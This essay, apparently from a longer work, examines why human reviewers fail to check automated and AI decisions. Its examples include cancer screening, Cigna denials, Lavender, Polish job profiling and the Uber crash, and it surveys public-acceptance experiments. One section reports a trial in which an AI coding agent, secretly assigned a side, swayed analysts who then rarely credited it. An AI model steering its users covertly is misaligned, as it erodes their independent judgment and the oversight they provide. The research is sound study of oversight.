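In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, though the operator must still take over in the hardest cases. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a study of endoscopists in Poland that may show this effect. After the doctors began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, the share of unassisted procedures in which they found one was about 6 percentage points lower than before. The study covered 1,443 unassisted procedures but did not randomise them. The doctors' total workload had also grown, so tiredness may explain part of the fall.

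Regular practice without the machine would help preserve the skill, but reviewers would lose the machine's help in those cases. The form of assistance may also matter. In research that Spatola reports, systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time than systems that supported deliberation did. When the answers were later wrong, people who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors.

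### The machine's account of the case

Many reviewers, unlike a radiologist who can look at the mammogram, know a case mainly through what the machine has prepared, and its framing may determine their decision before they begin to judge. In October 2026 Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, reported a randomised trial of this for the AI company Anthropic. They asked 50 professional analysts to use its coding agent, Claude Code, to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend either expanding or closing it.

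Each analyst had to make four choices of method and then the final recommendation. Each choice had two defensible options. For example, they could measure a farm's output per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. For every analyst and every choice, a secret coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

On the four choices of method, the analysts went with the agent 86 per cent of the time. A coin flip had decided which option the agent recommended, so they would have agreed with it about half the time if it had no influence. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned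 the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so the analysts had not accepted anything false, and this is not automation bias in the strict sense. Most of them would probably have been persuaded of the opposite had the coin landed the other way, so their agreement added little independent support, even though a good argument ought to persuade people. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

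The analysts may have failed to mention the agent without intending to deceive anyone. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the house and the neighbourhood. A written justification can therefore be sincere and still leave out the main influence on the decision. This matters for regulators who ask for written reasons as evidence of independent review.

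Analyses done with the agent also had far fewer serious flaws of method or coding: 6 per cent had them, against 55 per cent of those done without AI, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). All 50 people in the randomised trial had the agent, so the people without AI were a separate group and may have differed in other ways. But a gap that large is a good reason to keep the agent and change how it presents choices. The researchers suggest that it should make the strongest case for both options, or ask for the user's view first. The second suggestion looks weak by itself, given the heart-sound trial and the analysts who switched sides. A stronger check would be to give the raw material to somebody who has not seen the agent's work.

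### The cost of disagreeing

A reviewer who thinks the machine is wrong may still approve its output, because overruling it is risky. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. If an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, mock jurors sided with the patient 73 per cent of the time in the brain bleed case and 79 per cent in the lung cancer case. They sided with the patient less often if the AI had also missed the problem. The safest course for a radiologist is therefore to order more tests whenever the AI flags a problem, whether or not the tests are needed.

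Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. A law that protected only doctors who followed a faulty AI could increase deference, because it would make following the AI even safer for them. To reduce deference, the law would have to protect doctors who had good reasons to disagree with the AI but turned out to be wrong.

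Employers also create such pressures, and can remove them more easily than a legislature can. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping volume targets and choosing reviewers who do not benefit when an output is approved, the opposite of what Cigna did with its monthly scorecards.

### When deference is reasonable

Reviewers are sometimes right to defer to the machine. In the first ten recordings of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the people supervising it 81 per cent, so they would have done better by approving everything. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue more broadly in the medical journal JAMA that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding humans to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

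This argument supports deferring to a machine with a good record, but people often trust machines for other reasons. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in 16 imagined AI systems, described in written scenarios. A familiar interface and the approval of colleagues raised trust about six or seven times as much as high stated accuracy did. A colleague's approval can be a sensible guide to quality, but people who trust a machine because it is familiar will not trust it less when it starts to fail.

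Reviewers sometimes defer to a machine no more than they would to a person. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which hospital physicians adopted advice at almost the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a human specialist. People who work in teams have to accept most of what colleagues tell them, and they may extend that habit to machines.

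Reasonable trust in a machine becomes dangerous when the machine changes and nobody tells the reviewer. A single doctor sees too few cases, and finds out whether the machine was right in too few of them, to notice its accuracy fall from 96 to 90 per cent. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track thousands of cases, should share the responsibility for detecting faults.

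### Three systems in use

Researchers can separate these causes in experiments because they control the conditions. In working systems, the causes are mixed together, and outsiders often have only a few numbers and insiders' accounts to go on.

Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial and never saw any evidence that could have contradicted the software, so this was not automation bias in the strict sense. Workload and the scorecards are enough to explain what they did. Cigna disputes ProPublica's account and says that the system uses simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Patients may still have to pay the bill. Some of them sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed. A California law in force since January 2025 forbids insurers to let AI refuse care as medically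 unnecessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision and consider the patient's own medical history.

*"Lavender"* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name used in Gaza. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved its general use after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

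On this account, the check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. If the 90 per cent figure is right, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly. The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but they set no minimum time for doing so.

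In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Software calculated the profile from registration data and an interview, and a clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that clerks changed about 0.6 per cent of profiles. The labour ministry described the software as a tool to support clerks, who had the final say.

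Such a low override rate could also mean that the profiles were good, but the researchers pointed to clerks' lack of time, their fear of how supervisors would react and their belief that the computer was objective. The figure may also understate the clerks' influence, since they could shape a profile through the interview answers they typed in. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government needed a statute, not a ministerial regulation, to set the scope of the data. Poland abolished the profiles the following year.

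### Green's argument

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, drew a general conclusion from failures like these in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some insist that officials keep their discretion to overrule the software, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument runs as follows:

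1. These policies protect people only if the reviewers can tell when to follow the algorithm and when to overrule it.
2. The evidence indicates that reviewers mostly cannot. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and neither explanations nor training has reliably fixed this.
3. So the policies do not give the protection they promise.
4. Officials and vendors can nevertheless point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. This makes it easier to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, and to blame the reviewer when one does harm.
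5. The policies therefore legitimise such algorithms without fixing them.

Reviewers can also err when they override an algorithm. Green cites research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation if the defendant was Black. A policy that simply encouraged overrides could add biased decisions like these to the algorithm's own errors.

Some evidence goes against the second step. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow these scores, even when overruling them required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's report and the family's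 records, and the fault occurred during ordinary work, not in an experiment.

Clinicians also catch many errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), implying that they caught the rest. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites another study, in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in only 6 per cent of cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 57 studies, found excessive reliance in some and needless distrust in others, including cases where clinicians lost trust in a system after errors within its expected range.

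Reviewers' ability therefore varies with the setting, so "mostly cannot" is too strong as a general claim. Green's argument is stronger against policies that require a reviewer without checking whether reviewers can do the job in that setting.

### Can poor review be better than none?

Even a reviewer who misses most errors may be worth having. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a human took part. In the heart-sound trial, human supervision lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with the AI alone when the AI worked well, and raised it by 58 points when the AI failed completely. As a rough estimate, if those were the AI's only two states, human review would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was broken more than about 13 per cent of the time. A system that fails less often might still justify review if its failures are deadly and the reviewers' own mistakes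 are mild.

This weakens the third step of Green's argument, since a policy can fall short of its promise and still protect some people. It weakens the conclusion less, because "better than none" can mean that the algorithm with a reviewer does better than the algorithm alone, or better than whatever the agency would have done without the algorithm. In the later parts of the heart-sound trial, the supervised AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people working unaided. An agency could cite the first comparison to defend its reviewers even when the public would have been better off without the algorithm.

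Green's conclusion depends on comparing the software and its reviewer with the method they replaced. If an agency would have bought the software anyway, adding a weak reviewer is a small gain. But if the agency approved the software only because a reviewer was promised, and the software is worse than the old method, the promise did harm even if the reviewer catches a few errors. Green shows that many policies include such a promise. It is harder to show that a particular agency would otherwise have kept its old method, because that requires knowing how the agency decided to buy the software.

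### Oversight by institutions

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can provide it, for example from experiments with the staff who would do the work. The public would have to review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process before the algorithm came into use.

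This would show why reviewers defer to the software while the causes are still easy to fix. A trial with planted errors could show that clerks approve everything when they have 400 files a day and catch most mistakes when they have 40. The agency could then hire more clerks, drop the software or admit that it intends to automate the decision. None of the 41 policies would have to be based on the assumption that reviewers catch every error, because the agency would know roughly what share its own reviewers catch.

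The proposed testing takes time, and the delay does harm if the existing method is worse than the algorithm, as it may be where overworked officials decide inconsistently. The agency would also have to repeat the tests after launch, because staff can lose skill and the software can change. Few citizens will read a technical justification submitted for public approval, and those whom a benefits algorithm affects most are often the least able to attend a hearing. An agency could then cite a poorly attended consultation to defend a bad system, much as it now cites the reviewer.

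## Whether a human signature makes people accept a machine's decision

An agency that cites its human reviewers to defend a bad system assumes that the public finds reviewers reassuring, and legitimacy cover depends on the same assumption. Cigna's letters don't show whether it is true, because patients had other reasons not to appeal. Researchers can test the assumption by showing people the same decision with different accounts of who made it.

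The cover hypothesis makes three claims, which need separate tests:

1. *Presentation:* people accept a decision more readily when it appears to be human-reviewed than when the same decision appears to be automated.
2. *Emptiness:* the gain is as large when the review is empty as when it is real.
3. *Exposure:* the gain shrinks when people learn that the review was empty.

If the public can't see the review, it is almost trivially true that an empty signature wins as much acceptance as a careful one. A patient who has only a signed letter cannot react to how long the doctor spent on the file. The claim becomes interesting when people know something about what the reviewer does. Telling them that nobody read the file shows whether the signature works as cover or as ceremony. If they value it just as much afterwards, they were not won over by a false belief about the review.

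### The same decision with and without a person

Much of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers describe an invented case, vary its details at random and compare how people rate the versions. Henning and Langenbach (2024) used one to test the effect of a signature in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They recruited 4,250 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read official letters about three applications: an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's request for a daycare place and a student's application for a master's degree. About half saw letters with an official's signature, and the rest saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was entirely automated. The signed letters scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point fairness scale.

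The gap was nearly 0.6 points when the letter gave no reasons and about 0.2 points when it explained the outcome in the applicant's own case. The estimates imply that an automated letter with an individual explanation scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no reasons. An authority that wants people to think its decisions are fair would therefore gain more from explaining them than from adding a signature.

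This supports the presentation claim, with two reservations. The signature implied that an official had made the decision, rather than reviewed one made by a machine. The automated letters also both lacked a signature and included a statement about automation, so the effect of the signature alone is unknown.

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, added a human overseer to a machine. They asked 294 US online workers to rate 30 short descriptions each of algorithmic decisions about potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services or parole. The workers marked how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate" on a scale from −100 to +100. The share of wrong decisions varied from 10 to 50 per cent. The descriptions also varied what the organisation did about the algorithm:

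| What the organisation does | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Neither tells citizens about the program nor oversees it | −26 |
| Tells citizens that a computer program makes the decision | −4 |
| "Hires a professional to oversee the decision" | +9 |

With the other features held constant, involving the professional raised legitimacy by about 11 points more than notice alone. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered it by about 11 points. The professional therefore added roughly as much legitimacy as cutting the error rate from 30 to 20 per cent would have, although the stated error rate was the same with or without the professional. The benefit was greatest for parole (19 points) and policing (17 points) and close to zero for potholes, so an organisation has most to gain from a visible human where a wrong decision does the most harm.

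Respondents were not told what the professional did, so they could reasonably have pictured someone who would correct the errors. The sample was also not representative. Much of the gap between the first and last rows of the table comes from secrecy. Telling citizens openly that a computer makes the decision closed about two thirds of that gap, without any human oversight.

An earlier experiment that Waldman and Martin cite tests the presentation claim more directly, because it kept the decision identical. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel saw the same chart of how the European Union divides its budget. They read that the budget was decided by politicians, decided by an algorithm, or proposed by an algorithm and then passed by politicians. On a five-point scale, acceptance of the budget was about 0.37 points higher when politicians passed the algorithm's proposal than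 when the algorithm decided alone, and no lower than when politicians decided alone.

Ratings of whether the process was fair and appropriate followed the same pattern. But respondents still felt that citizens had less say when politicians approved the algorithm's proposal than when politicians decided without the algorithm. Respondents may also have assumed that politicians would debate and amend the proposal, as parliaments do with budgets.

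*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) discusses a finding that human oversight alone may not be enough to make an algorithm seem fairer. Perceived fairness also depends on the kind of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 US experiment in which people judged humans and algorithms similarly on mechanical tasks such as scheduling work, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

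### How much the person has to do

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied how much reviewing the official does. They asked 1,598 US online workers to rate the fairness of three government procedures: choosing areas for police searches, admitting pupils to a school and deciding where refugees should live. Each participant read about all three, with the same division of labour between human and machine in each.

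| Who does the work | Average fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A person decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| An algorithm assesses the case, and a person always analyses it too | 5.20 |
| The decision usually rests on the algorithm alone, and a person sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 |
| The algorithm decides, and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

Ratings were 0.56 points higher than under full automation when a person always analysed the case, and 0.20 points higher when a person only sometimes did. People therefore give a review much less credit when they know how limited it is, which counts against the emptiness claim, but they still give it some. They rated occasional review about the same as a purely human procedure, except in school admissions, where they preferred the human board.

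Occasional review was still real review, because the officials sometimes did the work and could always reverse the algorithm. Participants also received an honest description of it. An agency that passed off occasional review as full review might gain the difference between the two, about 0.36 points, until someone checked.

In these cases, involving a human raised perceived fairness from 4.64 to 5.20, but even the fully automated procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale. Most people did not need a human to find the procedure tolerable. A human provides legitimacy cover in the strict sense only if people's acceptance depends on the human, and this increase is weak evidence that it does.

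The other common method is the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran one in December 2019 with 2,143 UK residents, who compared systems for issuing work visas and parking permits. In every system an administrator processed the application, but an algorithm made between 25 and 100 per cent of the decision. Where the algorithm made the whole decision, the administrator's sign-off was only nominal, so the experiment provides direct evidence on how people respond to empty sign-off.

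Increasing the human share of the decision from nothing to 75 per cent made people only 4 percentage points more likely to choose a visa system. For parking permits the effect was 3 points where officials had little discretion and 1 point, indistinguishable from zero, where they had a lot. Other features of the visa system mattered more:

| Change to the visa system | Effect on the chance that people choose it |
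|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from 0 to 75 per cent | +4 points |
| Accuracy rises from 80 to 99 per cent | +18 points |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 points |
| Cost of an application rises from £10 to £1,000 | −20 points |

People in the experiment cared little how much of the decision the administrator made. This result fits the emptiness claim better than the US fairness ratings do. The results may differ because "75 per cent of the decision" is harder to picture than an officer who "will always conduct his or her own analysis". Every option included an administrator, so the experiment cannot show how much people valued having one at all.

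Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to soften people's objections to inaccurate or expensive systems, but found little evidence that it did. This is compatible with Waldman and Martin's finding that an overseer raised the legitimacy of systems that made many errors, because a person can make a faulty system somewhat more acceptable without making people mind its faults any less.

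Two later experiments had similar results. Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, had 1,213 US adults each judge five proposals to use an algorithm in a government programme. Human involvement made a proposal more acceptable, as did explanations, notice and the chance of a hearing. Judgements of efficiency depended most on the algorithm's accuracy, while judgements of fairness and acceptability depended most on the policy area. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports a US experiment in which people chose between imaginary medical visits. A clinician's presence made them 18.4 per cent more likely to choose a visit, but the AI's performance mattered more.

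Some of the German letters gave a reason with no content, saying only that the decision followed the "applicable regulations". This phrase raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with giving no reason. In the university case, signed letters with the phrase scored as well as signed letters that explained the individual decision, but in automated letters the individual explanation scored better. The signature may therefore have led people to accept an empty reason as a proper one, although this pattern appeared in only one of the three cases.

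### What happens when people find out

No experiment seems to have shown people a reviewed decision and then revealed that the review was only a formality. The only evidence on the exposure claim is therefore indirect.

The fairness ratings give a rough idea of the loss. People who knew review was occasional rated the procedure 0.36 points lower than people who believed it was thorough. But they had known this from the start, and someone who discovers that an agency misled them may react more strongly. Waldman and Martin's respondents gave their lowest ratings to organisations that said nothing about using a computer program, though those organisations had made no false claim.

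A direct test would give everyone the same refusal. One group would get an openly automated letter. The others would get a letter signed by an official as reviewer, and half of them would later learn that the official had signed a whole batch without opening the files. If acceptance among those who learned this fell to the level of the automated group, the signature had worked because people believed someone had checked. If it stayed higher, people value the signature even when they know no one checked. If it fell lower, the pretence itself reduced acceptance, and the agency would have done better to automate openly.

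Such a test would need about 940 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points at the usual standard of significance. This assumes that each person gives one rating and that individual ratings typically vary by about 1.55 points around the average, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed.

A study should also record what people do. In the vignette and conjoint experiments, participants rated or chose between imaginary procedures, and calling a decision unfair had no consequences for them. Their answers don't show whether they would obey such a decision, appeal against it or vote against the government that made it.

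### Other reasons to want a human

A human signature might make people more willing to accept a machine's decision without deceiving them. An official can hear an appeal, recognise an unusual hardship and answer for a mistake (who actually takes the blame is a separate matter). If that is why people want a human involved, a reviewer who does these things deserves the extra acceptance.

Several results fit the idea that people fear a machine will treat them as a number. In the permit experiment, the right to appeal mattered more than twice as much as the human share of the decision. Haim and Yogev's participants wanted hearings and explanations as well as human involvement. In the German letters, an individual explanation raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones. Such an explanation would ease the fear by showing people that the machine took their circumstances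 into account.

The other rival explanation is prejudice against machines. The legal scholar Woods, in *Robophobia*, argues that people are biased against "robots, algorithms, and other nonhuman deciders", and that this bias harms people. The examples include studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the human was less effective than the machine. In a 2018 survey of more than 2,000 patients, only 36 per cent would have agreed to robot-assisted surgery. Woods accepts that algorithms can discriminate and that people sometimes rely on them too much, but thinks a machine should be judged by whether it does better than the current method, not by whether it has flaws.

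Someone who shares this view could defend even an empty signature, but only if it leads people to accept a machine that decides better than officials do. An empty signature would lead people to accept a worse machine just as easily, and it would hide the comparison that Woods wants the public to make.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike full automation for reasons unrelated to its performance. Participants in the US fairness study thought the fully automated procedure was about as accurate as the human one but rated it less fair. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of their preference for thorough human review but none of their dislike of full automation. That dislike could reflect prejudice against machines or a wish for an official who can listen.

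Other findings don't fit well with a general prejudice against machines. Waldman and Martin also had 305 people rate decisions by humans. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the legitimacy of human decision-makers by about 15 points, compared with 11 for algorithms, although Woods argues that people tolerate more risk from humans. In the police searches, a human officer and a machine scored almost the same (4.51 and 4.50). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also mention an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the city's officers were Black. Presenting a decision as human adds little legitimacy, and may reduce it, if people distrust the humans concerned.

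The 2020 protests by British students against a formula that replaced their exams can be read in two ways. Woods mentions the students' slogan as a sign of anxiety about algorithms. Waldman and Martin connect the protests to a different complaint, that the grades relied on general data rather than information about the individual student. Respondents in their own study marked down decisions based on such data, and did so more when a human made them.

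These explanations predict different things about how people will react if they learn that the human did not really review the decision, and about what will happen as people get used to AI decisions.

| Why people want a human | If they learn the review was empty | Once they are used to AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| They believe the person catches errors | Acceptance falls to about the level of an automated decision | The preference fades if machines prove more accurate, and could reverse |
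| They want an appeal, empathy or someone who answers for the decision | Acceptance falls less if the person still provides these things | The preference lasts, unless other arrangements meet the same needs |
| They are biased against machines | Acceptance falls, because a machine turns out to have decided | The preference fades if it comes from unfamiliarity, and lasts if it runs deeper |

If people want a human to catch errors, an empty signature will lose its value as machines improve, because people will accept an openly automated decision just as readily. But demand for human signatures could last long after machines become more accurate than the signers if what people want is someone who listens.

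### Is acceptance of AI authority changing?

In the permit experiment, people who preferred to deal with officials in person or by phone chose visa systems with no human share in the decision 47 per cent of the time, and systems with a 75 per cent human share 54 per cent of the time. Among those who preferred apps, the human share made no clear difference. If familiarity with apps explains this, a human signature will matter less as more people grow up with such technology. But people who prefer apps are also younger on average and may differ in other ways. Knowledge of AI, measured by a short quiz, made no difference.

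A field experiment that began in February 2023 avoided this problem by randomly assigning whether an algorithm or a member of staff chose the jobs of more than 1,500 US online workers. One job paid three times as much as the other. Being under an algorithm's authority did not detectably change the workers' support for using AI in public policy, but the content of the job did. Some workers classified experts' predictions about AI. Those who read favourable predictions became more supportive and those who read unfavourable ones became less so, even if the predictions contradicted their earlier views. The effect was still present days later.

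One hiring decision gives people far less experience of AI than years of using it at work, but the result is still evidence against the idea that people will accept AI authority simply because they have encountered it. It suggests that they respond to what they learn about its consequences, so a scandal over a faulty benefits system could undo much of the acceptance built through familiarity. The algorithm did affect how the workers behaved on the job, including the time they put in and the quality of their work. People may therefore change how they behave towards AI in government even if their attitudes to it stay the same.

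Recent studies still find that people prefer humans. In *People trust human nurses more than AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that people found health advice more credible from a human nurse than from an AI, although how intuitive the advice seemed often mattered more than who gave it. But in a survey for the Center for the Governance of Change, published in 2019, 25 per cent of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

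These results do not show a trend, because each study used different questions, decisions and people. The EU budget and UK permit experiments were both run in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. Repeating either with the same wording would show whether politicians' approval, or an administrator's share of the decision, still makes as much difference.

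## The moral crumple zone: how blame falls on the nearest person

A person whose presence makes a machine's decision easier to accept is also an obvious person to blame if the decision does harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" after studying accidents with automated systems. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for what an automated or autonomous system does "may be misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over it.

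The term comes from car design, where the front of a car is built to crumple in a crash so that the metal absorbs the force and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the machine's operator absorbs the blame, whether or not anyone intended it, and people go on thinking the machine is sound.

Someone with limited control still has some control and can make a real mistake. They can be a moral crumple zone even then, if blaming them hides the role of others, such as designers or managers, who had as much control or more.

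### Scapegoats, gaps and fair blame

Scapegoating usually involves someone picking a victim, as when a minister blames a junior official for a policy the minister chose. A moral crumple zone can form without that choice, because the rules have already put a person in position to take the blame. In the United States, a decades-old regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, although computers now do most of the flying. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can officially have failed.

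Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible, for instance because the programmers could not foresee what it would do and the user could not control it. A moral crumple zone forms when people blame whoever was closest instead of accepting the gap and blaming nobody.

Blame is fair when it matches the control a person had. Judging whether it does requires knowing what the person could see and do, what the machine did, and who else could have prevented the harm.

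### Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, could override the automatic safety system but could not see what was happening in the reactor. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down, as designed. A valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier.

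No instrument showed the operators directly how much cooling water they had, so they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. The emergency pumps had started automatically, but with alarms going off, the operators concluded there was too much water and switched the pumps off, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures". The operators did make it much worse. But Elish points out that "human error" in such reports generally means the operator's error, even though the people who designed a control room without the right gauge were human too. So were the managers, who had known for weeks that the clogged part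 was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running.

### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had better information, at least at first. On 1 June 2009 they were flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the flight computer went into a mode without its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the plane's speed. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to push it down. More than a minute later the plane was still above 30,000 feet, and the crew could in theory have recovered easily.

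The aircraft's design then made the right action seem wrong. As the nose rose further, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became plausible again and the warning came back. The two control sticks moved independently, so when one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, neither could feel what the other was doing. Four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

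French investigators cited the cockpit's feedback and the crew's training as well as the crew's actions, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A typical story, from CNN, mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. This plane still had the old sensors.

Some of the blame was fair, since a trained crew should have recognised the stall in the first minute. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers, and had little practice at the flying they suddenly had to do themselves. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, but she objects to how blame is assigned for the accidents that remain.

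### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

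| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, then classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Registered an imminent collision and held back from braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
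| 0.02 | | Began to steer away |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it detected an emergency, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber's design left emergency braking in that situation to the driver. Uber also had the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems might interfere with each other. In simulations that Volvo later ran, which assumed perfect sensors, the Volvo's own braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

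Vasquez could probably have prevented the death too. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that controlled Uber's system, but its data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on another phone on the passenger seat.

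Uber had made distraction more likely. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). It rarely checked the video that would have shown whether drivers were watching the road. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

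Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault". The company soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

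Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that it had only been a matter of time before something happened.

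Either an attentive driver or working emergency brakes would probably have saved Herzberg. Vasquez chose to look away and Uber chose to do without those emergency brakes, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. The blame was divided wrongly, but she did deserve some of it, so the case fits Elish's definition only in part.

### Fumble bias

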